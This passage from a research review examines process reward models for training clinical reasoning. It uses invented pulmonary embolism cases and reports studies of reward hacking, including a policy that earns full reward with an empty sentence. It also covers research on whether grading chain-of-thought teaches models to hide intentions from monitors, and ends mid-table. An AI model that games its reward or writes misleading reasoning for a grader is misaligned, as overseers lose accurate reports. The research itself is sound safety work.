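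Matching intermediate values failed, which is surprising because a similar check on arithmetic worked well on GSM8K. The difference may be that the GSM8K policy already solved 45% of the problems after SFT, while the models in the price puzzle solved fewer than 1% of the answerable questions before training. A reward can only reinforce good steps that the policy sometimes writes. If the policy almost never writes them, adding correct traces or starting with easier cases is likely to help more, and both helped in these puzzles.

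The scorer also needs enough information to judge the step. FaithMed gave its judge the retrieved evidence and narrow questions about a single step, and the policy improved. In MedGuideX's tests, a judge that gave one overall score for agreement with a guideline did worse than the answer reward. When Pronesti and colleagues trained a policy to rate bias in clinical trials, rule checks with reference labels helped, but Med-PRM and an LLM judge made the policy less accurate.

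The clearest successes all kept the answer reward. The most promising design for clinical pathways would probably check each step against the path executed for that patient and normalise the step rewards separately from the answer reward. The studies here tested these parts in different settings, but none combined them on clinical guidelines.

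## How plausible but wrong steps come to be rewarded

A wrong step can earn reward because the scorer makes a mistake, or because the scorer works as designed but measures something other than whether the step is right for this patient. The table lists five ways this can happen, each with an invented step from a case of suspected pulmonary embolism (PE).

| Why the step earns reward | Invented step | What is wrong with it |
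|---|---|---|
| It sounds like valid reasoning | "Her Wells score of 7.5 is within the range of 4 or fewer, so PE is unlikely." | 7.5 is above 4 |
| It applies a correct rule to a misread patient | "His operation was 16 weeks ago, so it adds no points. Total 3, PE unlikely." | The record has 16 days, which makes the total 4.5 |
| It is too empty to be wrong | "We should assess her risk carefully before choosing a scan." | It would suit any patient |
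| It is true but doesn't support the answer | "Her legs look normal, and she has no cancer and no blood in her sputum. Answer: CTPA." | These findings add no points, so they give no reason for the scan |
| It agrees with the wrong guideline | "Wells score 3 and a negative D-dimer, so PE is unlikely." | She is 30 weeks pregnant, and the NICE tree doesn't cover pregnancy |

The main experiments on these failures come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. None involved patients, so the claim that medical scorers fail in the same ways is an inference.

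### Reasoning that sounds valid

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical solution in which one step sets the limits "5 ≤ x ≤ −5". No number satisfies both limits, but a PRM scored the step 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. The invented step about a Wells score of 7.5 contains the same kind of contradiction.

Song and colleagues attribute such scores to features unrelated to correctness, such as a step's length or its stock phrases. If steps with these features tended to get good labels in the training data, a PRM could reduce its loss by recognising the features instead of checking the logic.

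To find the features, the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down the PRM's internal activity into many separate components. They picked out the components whose strength differed between high-scoring wrong steps and all other steps. Then they recalculated the PRM's score $Y$ for a step $x$ with these components set to different strengths $z$, and averaged the results:

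$$\hat{R}(x) = \sum_{z} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\; P(Z = z).$$

$P(Z = z)$ is how often strength $z$ occurs across all steps. A step therefore gains nothing from having more of the feature than other steps.

When the corrected scores guided a search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. But the correction lowered the scores of high-scoring wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step at 0.973 would typically still score about 0.93. Song and colleagues also kept the policy fixed, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to produce other features that the correction doesn't cover.

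In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of style more directly by editing solutions and rescoring them. GPT-4o made the edits and checked that they had the intended effect, and the team manually reviewed the pairs with the largest score changes. The table shows the mean change for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
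|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

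Both PRMs' scores barely changed when the wording changed harmlessly, as they should. The scores were less reliable on real errors. Adding an unfounded assumption to a solution lowered its Skywork PRM score by only 0.15. A clinical equivalent would be to add "assuming she has never had a thrombosis" to a sound trace about a woman who has had one.

The results for unrelated questions are doubtful because the reported averages conflict with the paper's description of them. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, with falls in score clustering around 0.8, while Qwen largely failed to penalise it. But their averages show a larger fall for Qwen, and given the mean and spread they report for Skywork, at most about 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more.

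Style mattered much more once a policy had trained against a PRM. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork PRM as the scorer, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

The team then had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 contest and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The solutions scored 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from the wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may not reflect more correct reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed. Perhaps the policy had learned to write longer calculations that looked more like complete solutions.

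Rewording lowered scores by 0.02 for ordinary solutions and by 0.17 for the trained policy's solutions. The two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, so the comparison is rough. Still, ordinary solutions probably contain few of the phrases that a policy picks up in training because they raise its score, and a PRM that is unaffected by style in ordinary solutions may be affected by it in solutions from a policy trained to score well. Tiwari and colleagues also found that adding meaningless text could greatly raise the smallest PRM's scores for wrong solutions, although the two larger PRMs were mostly unaffected.

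This experiment was close to a worst case. The policy could solve hardly any of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to reinforce, and wrong answers did not reduce its reward. Training would push a clinical policy less toward tricks if the policy already answered most questions correctly and was also rewarded for correct answers. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because in the VeriGate experiments a small policy trained on PRM scores alone also did badly on school mathematics.

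### Too many steps labelled correct

Some of this leniency may come from the labels. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K, the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. One wrong step keeps a solution from being correct throughout, even if every step before it is correct. Similarly, three of the five steps in the invented wrong-branch trace about the woman with the hip replacement are accurate.

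When a process reward model trained with cross-entropy can't tell whether a step is right, the score that minimises its expected loss is the share of correct labels among the steps it can't tell apart. If that share matched the whole dataset, the step would score 0.73. The model would then rate a doubtful step as probably correct because most steps in the dataset are labelled correct.

The Qwen PRM fits this account. On PRMBench, a benchmark for step scorers, it accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. Some other scorers were similarly lenient, but not all. GenPRM rejected 74% of wrong steps, but also almost half of the correct ones.

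Agrawal and colleagues propose a different way to train PRMs, which they call PRISM. Instead of judging one step at a time, the PRM compares a right step and a wrong step that could both follow the same beginning. For example, after "Wells total 7.5", the right next step might be "PE is likely, so CTPA" and the wrong one "Her D-dimer is negative, so no scan". If the PRM scores them $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$, the loss is

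$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(r^{+} - r^{-}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the right step leads by 1, and 1.31 if the wrong step leads by 1. A PRM can't reduce this loss by scoring everything highly, because every pair contains one step of each kind.

The human labels provided about 26,000 pairs. The team raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and labelling them as wrong next steps. In a PE trace, "Answer: CTPA" would be labelled wrong if it came straight after the patient's symptoms. That should teach a PRM to give low scores to steps that jump to a conclusion. But many clinical steps can come in any order. A doctor may ask about contrast allergy before or after adding up the Wells score, and if the original solution asks afterwards,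 this method would label the earlier question as wrong.

PRISM starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones. It discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the right one, because these tend to be too hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs are also likely to include the most plausible wrong steps, so PRISM may learn least from the errors that matter most here.

Even so, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Both changes to the training seem to matter. Paired training on a smaller set without the extra wrong steps lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to only about 61%, and the extra data with the ordinary loss lowered it to only 67%.

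Agrawal and colleagues argue that this trade is worth making, because accepting wrong steps misleads the policy while rejecting correct ones mostly slows it down. They prove a version of this for choosing among many sampled answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers the scorer accepts and $\beta$ the share of correct answers it rejects. If we pick an accepted answer at random from a very large sample, the chance that it is correct is

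$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, as in the proof, this chance equals 1 however many correct answers it rejects. But once $\alpha$ is above zero, rejecting correct answers lowers the chance too. If half the answers were correct and the PRMBench rates for steps applied to whole answers, the chance would be 58% with the original PRM and 65% with PRISM. It would be 67% if PRISM accepted just as few wrong answers but rejected no more correct ones than the original PRM.

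The benefit in reinforcement learning was mixed. A small policy trained with PRISM's scores reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM's, and also did better on MATH-500 and AMC. It did slightly worse on two of the other three benchmarks and scored zero on the third with either PRM. In the VeriGate experiments, a policy of the same size reached 71.1% on GSM8K with the answer reward alone. The setups may differ in detail, but the gap is far too large to recommend PRISM's scores as the only reward.

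### A correct rule and a misread patient

The man whose operation was 16 days ago scores 1.5 points for the surgery and 3 because no other diagnosis is more likely. His total is 4.5, so he needs a scan. If a trace records the 16 days as 16 weeks, his total falls to 3 and the next step is a D-dimer test instead. Every later step can follow correctly from the wrong value, as in the intensive-care scores that Staniek and colleagues tested, so a scorer can find the error only by comparing the trace with the patient's record.

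Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much scorers depend on the question. They scored mathematical solutions, then removed or altered part of the input and scored them again. Deleting the whole question changed the scores less than deleting half of the reasoning did, and it had little effect on which solutions the scorer chose. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without a scorer, 66.5% when a PRM chose the best of 16 solutions, and 66.1% when the PRM chose without the question.

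Xu and colleagues conclude that these scorers mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. The results also fit a milder interpretation. Mathematical solutions usually restate the facts they use, so removing the question may remove little information. A capable policy also rarely misreads a short problem, so few of the 16 solutions would have contained an error detectable only from the question.

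PRMs can use the question, at least when it plainly contradicts the solution. Of the changes Xu and colleagues made to the question, replacing its numbers with random ones had the largest effect. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, new numbers lowered the scores by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork.

Clinical conflicts are often harder to spot than mathematical ones. A short mathematical problem may contain three numbers, all of which matter, while a hospital record contains dozens of values and a trace may misread just one. In the invented step, "16" appears in both the record and the trace, and only the unit is wrong. Both groups also found that scores changed less when the question was replaced with an unrelated one than when only its numbers were changed. By analogy, a fluent trace about the previous patient might lose less reward than a trace about the right patient with the wrong heart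 rate.

The most reliable defence is probably to check each stated finding against the record, much as verifiable process supervision checks claims about chess positions. This works well for a heart rate or a creatinine value, but less well when the date of an operation appears only in a free-text letter, because the program that reads the letter may make the same mistake as the policy. For a trained PRM, designers can add pairs of cases with identically worded steps but one different finding in the record. GUIDER's word matching can't replace either method, because it ignores most clinical numbers.

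### Steps too empty to be wrong

In their other training run, Tiwari and colleagues used the Qwen PRM as the reward. The mean reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen PRM's developers trained it to locate the first wrong step, and an empty sentence contains no mathematics, so it contains no error. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole trace, so each further step can only lower the reward or leave it the same. Suppose the PRM has a 5% chance of marking down any step with real content. A five-step solution would then avoid a low score only about 77% of the time, while an empty sentence would avoid it almost every time.

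The Qwen PRM penalised unfounded assumptions and mismatched numbers more heavily than the Skywork PRM. That strictness didn't protect it, and may have increased the policy's incentive to say nothing. The same could happen with PRISM, which makes a PRM more likely to reject steps, if the PRM's scores were the only reward.

An answer reward should prevent this complete collapse, because a trace with no answer would not earn it. An answer gate would also withhold the process reward from such a trace. But neither prevents a milder version, such as "The clinical picture warrants imaging. Answer: CTPA." The answer is correct, nothing in the trace is false, and a busy clinician might write something similar. But it leaves out the Wells score, the branch and any check for obstacles to the scan, so a reader can't tell whether the policy accounted for them.

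The reward has to require specific content to discourage vague traces. A rule check can require a Wells total and a choice between "likely" and "unlikely", and give no credit if either is missing. The policy then has to make a claim that could be wrong. Rewarding coverage of a reference path or an evidence graph has a similar effect, although it can also reward a policy for just listing facts.

### True steps that don't support the answer

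A scorer that judges each statement separately would accept the invented step about normal legs, no cancer and clear sputum, because all three findings match the patient's record. CTPA is the right answer for her, so the response would also pass an answer gate. But the findings all score zero on the Wells scale, and a reader who applied the guideline to them alone would conclude that PE was unlikely.

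The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of failure as a loss of information. Any scorer reduces a long piece of reasoning to one or a few numbers, so very different traces can have the same score. A scorer that checks only the answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Scoring the steps reduces this problem, but an irrelevant true step can still earn as much as a relevant one unless the reward also covers the links between steps.

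Some evidence suggests that training can weaken these links. In the chess experiments, the policy's answers agreed with its reasoning less often after training with the answer reward alone. Scorers may also fail to detect missing support. When Xu and colleagues deleted the first half of every solution, the PRM's choice among 16 solutions still had an average accuracy of 65.5%. It kept about half of its improvement over using no scorer, even though the steps that the rest relied on were gone. Deleting the first half did change the PRM's rankings considerably more than deleting the question, so the early steps had some influence.

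A coherence check like the one Pronesti and colleagues used can catch this problem when it is visible. It would apply the guideline's decision tree to the three findings, reach "PE unlikely" and report a conflict with CTPA.

A harder case is a trace whose steps support the answer but had no part in producing it. The policy might recognise a familiar pattern, such as breathlessness after surgery, settle on CTPA and then write a correct Wells calculation to support it. The text would contain no errors, and the weakness would appear only in a patient for whom the pattern misleads, where the policy might adjust the calculation to fit the wrong answer. Designers can test for this by changing a finding that should reverse the decision and checking whether the reasoning and the answer both change.

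### Agreement with the wrong guideline

A pathway scorer could be completely accurate and still reward the wrong step for the pregnant woman, because the step follows NICE's tree exactly but the tree doesn't apply to her. Improving the scorer would only make it reward the mistake more consistently. Paired training and corrections for style have no effect on this problem, and we can learn little about it from the mathematics experiments, because arithmetic isn't revised the way guidelines are.

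Outdated recommendations can also cause wrong steps to be rewarded. In FaithMed's leprosy case, the policy seems to have applied out-of-date evidence. The case shows what such an error might look like, but it doesn't prove that training caused it.

An answer reward helps only if the recorded answer comes from a source other than the guideline. In MedGuideX, the recorded answers come from the guideline functions, so they would be as outdated as the guideline. If the answer came from a scan or from a specialist who had examined the patient, it would sometimes contradict the old guideline, and a trace that followed it would lose the reward.

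Designers can prevent some of these errors by starting each tree with questions about whether the guideline applies, and by rewarding "this guideline does not cover the patient" as a correct output. They can also write known exceptions into the tree, as Staniek and colleagues did. Recording the guideline's date with every path makes it easier to find the paths that need replacing after an update. But a policy that has already learned the old recommendation would still need further training, or access to the new guideline when it answers.

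Individual circumstances are much harder to build into the reference path. A woman with advanced cancer and a Wells score of 5.5 may not want any more scans. NICE recommends *offering* CTPA, and she can refuse. A good trace would then record her refusal and discuss whether to treat her without a scan, but the reference path ends at CTPA. No tree can list every good reason for departing from it. It may be better to leave such cases out of the automatic reward, or have clinicians grade them, than to teach the policy that departures are mistakes.

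### Writing for the grader

Many of these defences involve inspecting the policy's reasoning more closely, which raises an objection from AI safety. Developers monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. If the reward depends on that reasoning, training may teach the model to leave such intentions out.

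In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI calls direct grading of a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) "one of the clearest risks to monitorability". The concern is that a model will produce misleading reasoning because that reasoning scores well.

Pathway rewards usually grade a policy's written steps against a reference path. Suppose a policy writes "She seems anxious, so this is probably a panic attack" and concludes that a patient has no pulmonary embolism. That sentence matches nothing in the reference path and may lower the reward. Training could then make the policy rely less on the patient's anxiety, which is what the designers want. It could instead make the policy stop mentioning her anxiety and write out a Wells score, while still basing its answer on the same impression. The trace would look better, but it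 would no longer contain the one sentence that showed a doctor why not to trust it.

We don't know how much grading it takes to cause this. OpenAI discovered that the language models that graded some of its recent training runs had been able to see the chain of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research assessed the evidence that this did not damage monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading. Accidental exposure in part of the training also probably exerts less pressure than a reward that deliberately scores every step.

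However, a clinical trace is partly a document for other people to read, like a doctor's notes, so it is reasonable to expect it to be accurate and complete, and to reward a model for writing it well. The conflict arises when the same text has to be both a polished explanation and a candid record of how the model reached its answer.

One way around this is to let the policy reason freely in a scratchpad that no scorer reads, then state a short path and an answer for grading. Some existing methods have parts of this design. GUIDER's policy writes a short path before its answer, and the program that Pronesti and colleagues used reads only the step names and labels, not the text between them. Leaving that text unread was a weakness when the aim was to check every claim, but it would be an advantage here.

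Separating the scratchpad from the scored path removes the direct incentive to tidy up the scratchpad, because a candid scratchpad earns the same reward as a sanitised one if the path and the answer are the same. Some indirect pressure remains, because GRPO would normally also reinforce the scratchpad text that preceded a high-scoring path. The same model also writes both parts, so habits learned in one could spread to the other.

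Research on how well models can control their reasoning gives some support for keeping the scratchpad ungraded. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents models' difficulty with this as reassuring for safety. The tests gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the models succeeded between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, and most stayed below 10%. They followed instructions about the final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

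A separately stated path would be part of the final output, which models can control much more easily than their scratchpad reasoning. Training a policy to state the path in the required form should therefore be easy, but the stated path would be weaker evidence of what led to the answer. The scratchpad would be better evidence, as long as training did not shape it. However, these tests measured whether models could change their reasoning when told to. A reward that favoured certain reasoning over thousands of updates might change it much more.

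The policy also may not have used the separate path it wrote. Designers could compare a sample of paths with their scratchpads and treat a mismatch as a warning, such as a path with a careful Wells calculation when the scratchpad was about anxiety. But they would have to keep the result out of the reward, because rewarding agreement between the two would again teach the policy to write its scratchpad for a grader.

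## Testing the reward before and after training

A team can find many of these failures before training by giving the scorer steps with known faults. It needs other tests during and after training, because training changes the kind of steps the policy writes. The evidence on these tests is clinical, but comes mostly from exam questions and written cases, not patient care.

### Which wrong steps get through

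The easiest test uses a few traces written for it. The invented wrong-branch trace about the woman with the hip replacement is a good first one. Others could get her heart rate wrong, list her findings without connecting them, or contain only the sentence "we should assess her risk carefully". Each of these flawed traces should score well below the sound trace, and rewording the sound trace should barely change its score. If the vague sentence scores higher than the sound trace, the scorer isn't ready to be used in training.

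A team needs thousands of labelled steps, not a handful of traces, to measure how often the scorer accepts wrong steps. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a collection, drawn from seven sets of medical questions. Some questions came with expert reasoning. For the others, a language model wrote traces, and the researchers kept those that reached the recorded answer. Language models then put one to three kinds of error into a copy of each trace, and a program compared the two texts to confirm which steps had changed.

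The 14 kinds of error include deleting a step that later steps depend on, removing a safety check, ignoring something about the patient, inventing a finding and changing a number. In one example, the altered trace contains an invented result for AFP (a tumour marker), uses it in two later steps and still reaches the right diagnosis.

Eighty-six physicians from large Chinese hospitals reviewed the labels, and a second physician checked almost every review. In a sample of 1,000 traces, physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. But the team adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 cases where the correction failed this vote. The vote probably removed some of the physicians' mistakes. It may also have removed errors that physicians can detect but language models can't, and a medical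 scorer needs to be tested on those errors.

The final test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps. Each question has a sound trace and an altered one. The overall score in the table averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. The last column is a separate calculation based on the two rates. It gives the share of accepted steps that would be wrong if a third of all steps were wrong, roughly the proportion in the altered traces. A scorer that accepted steps at random would get 33%.

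| Scorer (%) | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Overall score | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge | 82.5 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, as a judge | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B, as a judge | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 31 |
| Meditron3-8B, as a judge | 9.7 | 96.4 | 46.8 | 32 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8 | 39.9 | 56.1 | 17 |
| PRM trained by Zheng and colleagues | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 | 11 |

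QwQ-32B catches more wrong steps than any other scorer in the table, but it also rejects most of the right ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that a step is right. Approval from Meditron3-8B is equally uninformative because it approves nearly every step.

Med-PRM rejects 60% of correct steps when a step needs a score of at least 0.5 to be accepted, though a lower cut-off might suit it better. A policy trained on its scores could lose reward for much of its sound reasoning. This may help explain why Med-PRM made the policy worse when Pronesti and colleagues used it to reward reasoning about clinical trials.

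The PRM in the last row learned from 6,870 other questions with errors that the team had inserted in the same way, so its high score partly reflects training on this kind of error. The best PRM trained on mathematics caught only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps.

Even the strongest PRM caught only 68.8% of steps with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite, compared with 97.5% of those with a wrong number. In a trace about pulmonary embolism, a missing safety check might mean ordering CTPA without checking kidney function, and a missing prerequisite might mean interpreting the D-dimer before calculating the Wells score.

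Adding training examples of error types that are often missed can improve detection. Examples with missing safety checks raised detection of those errors by 20 percentage points compared with the same amount of other training data, although false alarms on sound traces also rose slightly. Examples with missing prerequisites raised detection by only 7 points.

The PRM also detected fewer wrong steps in traces that began as a language model's reasoning (69%) than in those that began as an expert's (81%). The 69% figure is the better guide to how the PRM will perform in training, because the policy is also a language model.

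### Why a good score may not survive training

A scorer with good test results could fail later. Suppose it rejects 80% of wrong steps and accepts 90% of right ones, and 5% of the policy's steps are wrong before training. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong, and the scorer accepts 10 of them. It also accepts 855 of the 950 right steps, so about 1% of the accepted steps are wrong.

The 80% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose four in five wrong steps are obvious, and the scorer catches 90% of those but only 40% of the subtle ones. Training discourages the obvious errors, because they lose reward, and reinforces many of the subtle ones. By the end, nearly all the remaining errors may be subtle, and the same scorer would then catch only about 40% of wrong steps.

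Wrong steps may also become more common if they are easier to write than right ones and usually earn as much reward. If they reach 40% of all steps, then out of every 1,000 steps, 240 of the 400 wrong ones are accepted, along with 540 of the 600 right ones. About 31% of the accepted steps are now wrong.

| Wrong among accepted steps | Scorer catches 80% | Scorer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps are wrong | 1.2% | 3.4% |
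| 40% of steps are wrong | 12.9% | 30.8% |

The scorer hasn't changed, so repeating the original test would still give 80% and 90%. Before training, a team should look at the error type that the scorer catches least often, since training may favour that type. Catch rates can differ widely between error types, as with the PRM that caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

A team can partly reproduce the effect of training against the scorer, without training anything, by sampling many traces for each case and keeping the highest-scoring one. Zheng and colleagues did this with their own PRM, using 64 traces per question, three policies and two sets of exam questions. In five of the six combinations of policy and question set, the top-scoring trace had the right answer less often than a majority vote did. With the Meerkat policy on MedQA, accuracy was 75.8% by majority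 vote and 70.1% for the top-scoring trace.

Majority voting is a hard baseline to beat, and the top-scoring trace may still have been better than one picked at random. But the result shows that a PRM can do very well on labelled steps and still be unreliable at picking a single trace. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores improved accuracy in all six combinations, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but reinforcement learning has no such vote to limit the effect of scoring errors.

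The test is worth repeating with 4, 16 and 64 traces. If the top score keeps rising while the accuracy of the chosen traces falls, the scorer is probably rewarding something other than sound reasoning, and training would likely amplify it.

### What to watch during training

Once training begins, the team should track the process reward, answer accuracy on held-out cases, and an independent check of the steps. The table shows how to read the three together.

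| Process reward | Answer accuracy | Independent check of steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improves | Training is working so far |
| Rises | Flat | Flat or worse | The policy is exploiting the scorer |
| Rises | Flat | Improves | The policy reasons better about cases it already got right |
| Rises | Rises | Worse | The answers are improving but the reasoning is not |

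The combination in the last row is easy to miss, because process reward and accuracy both look healthy.

The independent check should work differently from the scorer, because a second PRM trained on the same labels would probably miss the same subtle errors. One option is to run the guideline's decision tree on new artificial patients and compare the results with the policy's stated values, provided the reward doesn't use the same comparison. Another is to have a clinician read a small sample of steps from each saved version of the policy.

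The clinician should read steps that the scorer *accepted*, because any wrong steps among them are earning reward. Even a small sample can reveal a collapse like the one in the assumed example. A clinician who reads 60 accepted steps should find about 19 wrong ones if the error rate is 31%, but usually one or none if it is 1%.

### Three questions about each step

After training, the team can examine the policy's reasoning more thoroughly. It should check separately whether each step is true, follows the guideline and influenced the answer. The invented steps below all concern the woman with the hip replacement, whose Wells score is 7.5.

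| Invented step | Is it true? | Does it follow the reference path? | Does it influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her heart rate of 112 adds 1.5 points." | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since her total is above 4 without it |
| "Her D-dimer is below the threshold for her age." | Yes | No, because the path goes straight to CTPA | Yes, if the trace then rules out an embolism |
| "She has active cancer, which adds 1 point." | No | It applies the rule correctly to a false finding | Probably not |
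| "She has declined a scan, so we should discuss treating her without one." | Yes, if the record confirms it | No | Yes |

A single grade for "good reasoning" would hide these differences. The second and fourth steps are both true and both depart from the guideline pathway, but the second is dangerous and the fourth is good medicine.

### Whether the steps are true

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about relying on accuracy. Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate traces that a stronger DeepSeek model had written for MedQA questions, then compared its reasoning before and after training. They used no process reward, so the study doesn't show what a pathway reward would do, but any team could use the same audit.

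For each of the 1,273 test questions, the team took one trace and split it into steps. They gave an LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and one step at a time. They told it to ignore tone and confidence and decide only whether the step contained a factual error. A clinical expert also judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

| Result (%) | Before training | After training | DeepSeek teacher |
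|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one attempt | 72.9 | 76.3 | |
| Correct answers, majority of 64 attempts | 74.7 | 84.4 | |
| Wrong steps, main audit | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Wrong steps where both versions answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 | |
| Wrong steps, judge not shown the correct answer | 28.8 | 46.2 | |
| Wrong steps, clinical expert's estimate | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

The answers improved while the steps got worse. Keeping only traces with correct answers wouldn't have solved this, because 37.5% of the steps in the fourth row were still wrong after training.

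According to the published counts, an average trace had about 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones before training, and about 3.2 of each afterwards. The policy wrote more wrong steps, but the bigger change was that it wrote far fewer correct ones. This would not be clear from a percentage alone, so it is better for an audit to report the counts too.

The model's answers improved even though its reasoning got worse. Jiang and colleagues found that training corrected the majority vote on 159 questions and spoiled it on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the model's second most common answer. A small shift towards the right option is enough to change a vote, even if some sentences in the trace are false.

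The proportion of cautious language, such as "may" and "likely", hardly changed after training, even though errors had become much more common, so readers would have had little warning of them.

We shouldn't take the 50.3% as the true error rate. Excluding steps on which it gave no verdict, another judge, GLM-4-32B, found errors in 9.7% of steps before training and 17.3% afterwards. GLM and a third judge agreed only moderately on individual steps, with a kappa of 0.43. All the judges found that the error rate rose after training, so the direction of the change is much more reliable than its size.

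The expert's result is weaker support than it looks. If the 150 steps were divided about equally between the three models, the 13-point gap between the two versions of Qwen could easily be chance. The gap between either version and the teacher is too large to be easily explained by chance.

The effect of imitation on reasoning varied by model. The share of wrong steps rose less in larger Qwen models, from 22.8% to 30.6% in the one with 32 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, which started with many more errors, it fell from 56.5% to 49.1%, and accuracy rose. A team therefore has to audit its own policy, and should include a version from before training, because an error rate after training means little without an earlier rate to compare it with.

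### Whether the steps follow the guideline

Agreement with a guideline needs a separate test, preferably on cases not built from the training trees. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, tested models on 2,400 real hospital cases covering four common abdominal conditions. The models followed neither diagnostic nor treatment guidelines and diagnosed patients significantly less accurately than physicians.

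Those models are old now, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but checking for order effects is still useful. The models' answers changed with the order in which they received the information. A reference path depends on the patient's findings, not on their order in the notes, so a team can shuffle the findings in the record and check whether the policy still takes the same branch.

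Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, argue that some variation in cancer care decisions is a normal part of reasoning under uncertainty, so a test with one reference decision may count a reasonable alternative as wrong. A good audit would therefore have a program flag every departure from the guideline and a clinician decide which ones are justified. If training removes the justified departures too, the policy follows the guideline more closely but is no safer.

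### Whether the steps influenced the answer

A trace can be true and follow the guideline but still misrepresent how the policy reached its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions.

Afolabi and colleagues had each model write up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the answers didn't depend on many of the stated steps.

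The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Several findings often support the same answer, and removing one of them should not change it. The woman with the hip replacement has a Wells score of 7.5, and no single item is worth more than 3 points, so deleting any one item leaves her above 4. A policy that used every finding as it claimed would still recommend CTPA each time. The test also deletes part of the question rather than the written step, so it measures whether a finding was necessary more directly than whether the reasoning was.

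Deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they changed right answers to wrong ones. This is weak evidence against the stated reasoning, because ChatGPT had answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly. Some answers would probably also change without any deletion, and rerunning the unaltered questions would show how many.

The team got much clearer results by ending the question with a misleading hint, a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

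| Result with a wrong hint (%) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the hint | 92 | 86 | 89 |
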